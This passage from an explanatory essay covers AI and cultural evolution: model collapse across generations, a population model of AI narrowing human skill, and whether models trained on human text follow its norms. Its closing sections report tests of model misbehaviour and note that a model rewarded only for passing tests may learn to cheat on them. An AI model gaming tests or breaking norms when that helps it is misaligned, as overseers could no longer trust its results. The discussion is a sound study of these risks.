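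Accumulation also requires selection, some way of keeping what works. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained each generation of a model on text from the previous one, for ten generations. At first the text became more systematic, with similar sentences for similar meanings, but a score for this peaked at 0.47 in the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding the 30% of passages that did worst on tests of whether they conveyed information prevented the decline, while discarding 30% at random did not. Without selection, transmission and repetition, two of the conditions for cumulative culture, eventually made the text less systematic.

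### Whether AI narrows human culture

Farrell and colleagues worried in 2025 that large models, which reproduce common patterns best, might make human culture more uniform. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues explored this in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026), using Henrich's model of population size. They assume that AI reduces both α, the typical loss in copying an expert, and β, the spread of learners' results. In their model, using AI for suggestions lowers α by 20% and β by 5%, while letting AI do most of the work lowers both by 50%.

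Putting these figures into Henrich's equation, with α starting at 7 and β at 1 as in the earlier example, shows why this could be a problem.

| | Average learner's shortfall from the expert | Change per generation with 1,000 learners | With 10,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6.4 | +0.5 | +2.8 |
| AI for suggestions | 5.1 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| AI does most of the work | 3.2 | +0.2 | +1.4 |

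People who let AI do most of the work come closest to the expert, so each person has a reason to use it that way. But if everyone does, hardly anyone surpasses the expert, and the population improves more slowly than it would without AI. The loss is greater in large populations, because more of their progress comes from unusually good results. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, groups that relied heavily on AI were ahead at first, but groups that used it for suggestions overtook them after 18 generations. Heavy use still spread wherever people mixed freely, and lighter use could win only when groups stayed fairly separate, which gave the more successful groups time to pull ahead.

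The reductions in α and β are assumptions chosen to illustrate the effect, and the model leaves out discoveries made by AI. The unit distance proof added to the variety of ideas in mathematics, because the AI tried something that most experts thought wouldn't work. AI may therefore make ordinary essays and designs more alike while widening the range of approaches in fields where a computer can check the results. Even in those fields, the range may not widen if a few similar models do most of the research. *TERRALINGUA* cites research in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partly connected, as Derex and Boyd found with people.

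### Do values come with the skills?

Culture transmits norms as well as techniques. An apprentice learns to mend a roof, and also learns that it is wrong to charge for work she hasn't done. Human writing is full of norms too, in court judgments, advice columns, religious texts and novels, so a model trained on it can usually describe what honesty requires.

People can know a norm and still break it, as drivers do when they speed. The human record also describes swindlers as vividly as honest people, and a model has to understand swindling well to predict what a swindler will say next. Learning to predict text can therefore teach a model what the norms are without determining which of them it will follow. To find out, researchers have to put the model in situations where breaking a norm would help it and see what it does.

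Anthropic's research on this has produced mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero in a test that used fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised scores on that test but made no difference in separate audits.

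These results resemble O'Madagain and Tomasello's example of the apprentice who had to know what the sinew on an arrow was for before she could replace it safely. If the same is true of norms, the explanations in the human record could be more useful for training than a long list of approved actions.

In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May experiments, where one of the methods tested failed in the same way. Teaching reasons may work better than most of the methods Lindsey had in mind, or its benefits may also not extend to situations less like the ones researchers have tested.

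Skills are easier to train than honesty. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at writing both. Nobody has an equally reliable check for honesty. A model rewarded only for passing tests may learn to cheat on them, even if it can still identify cheating as wrong.
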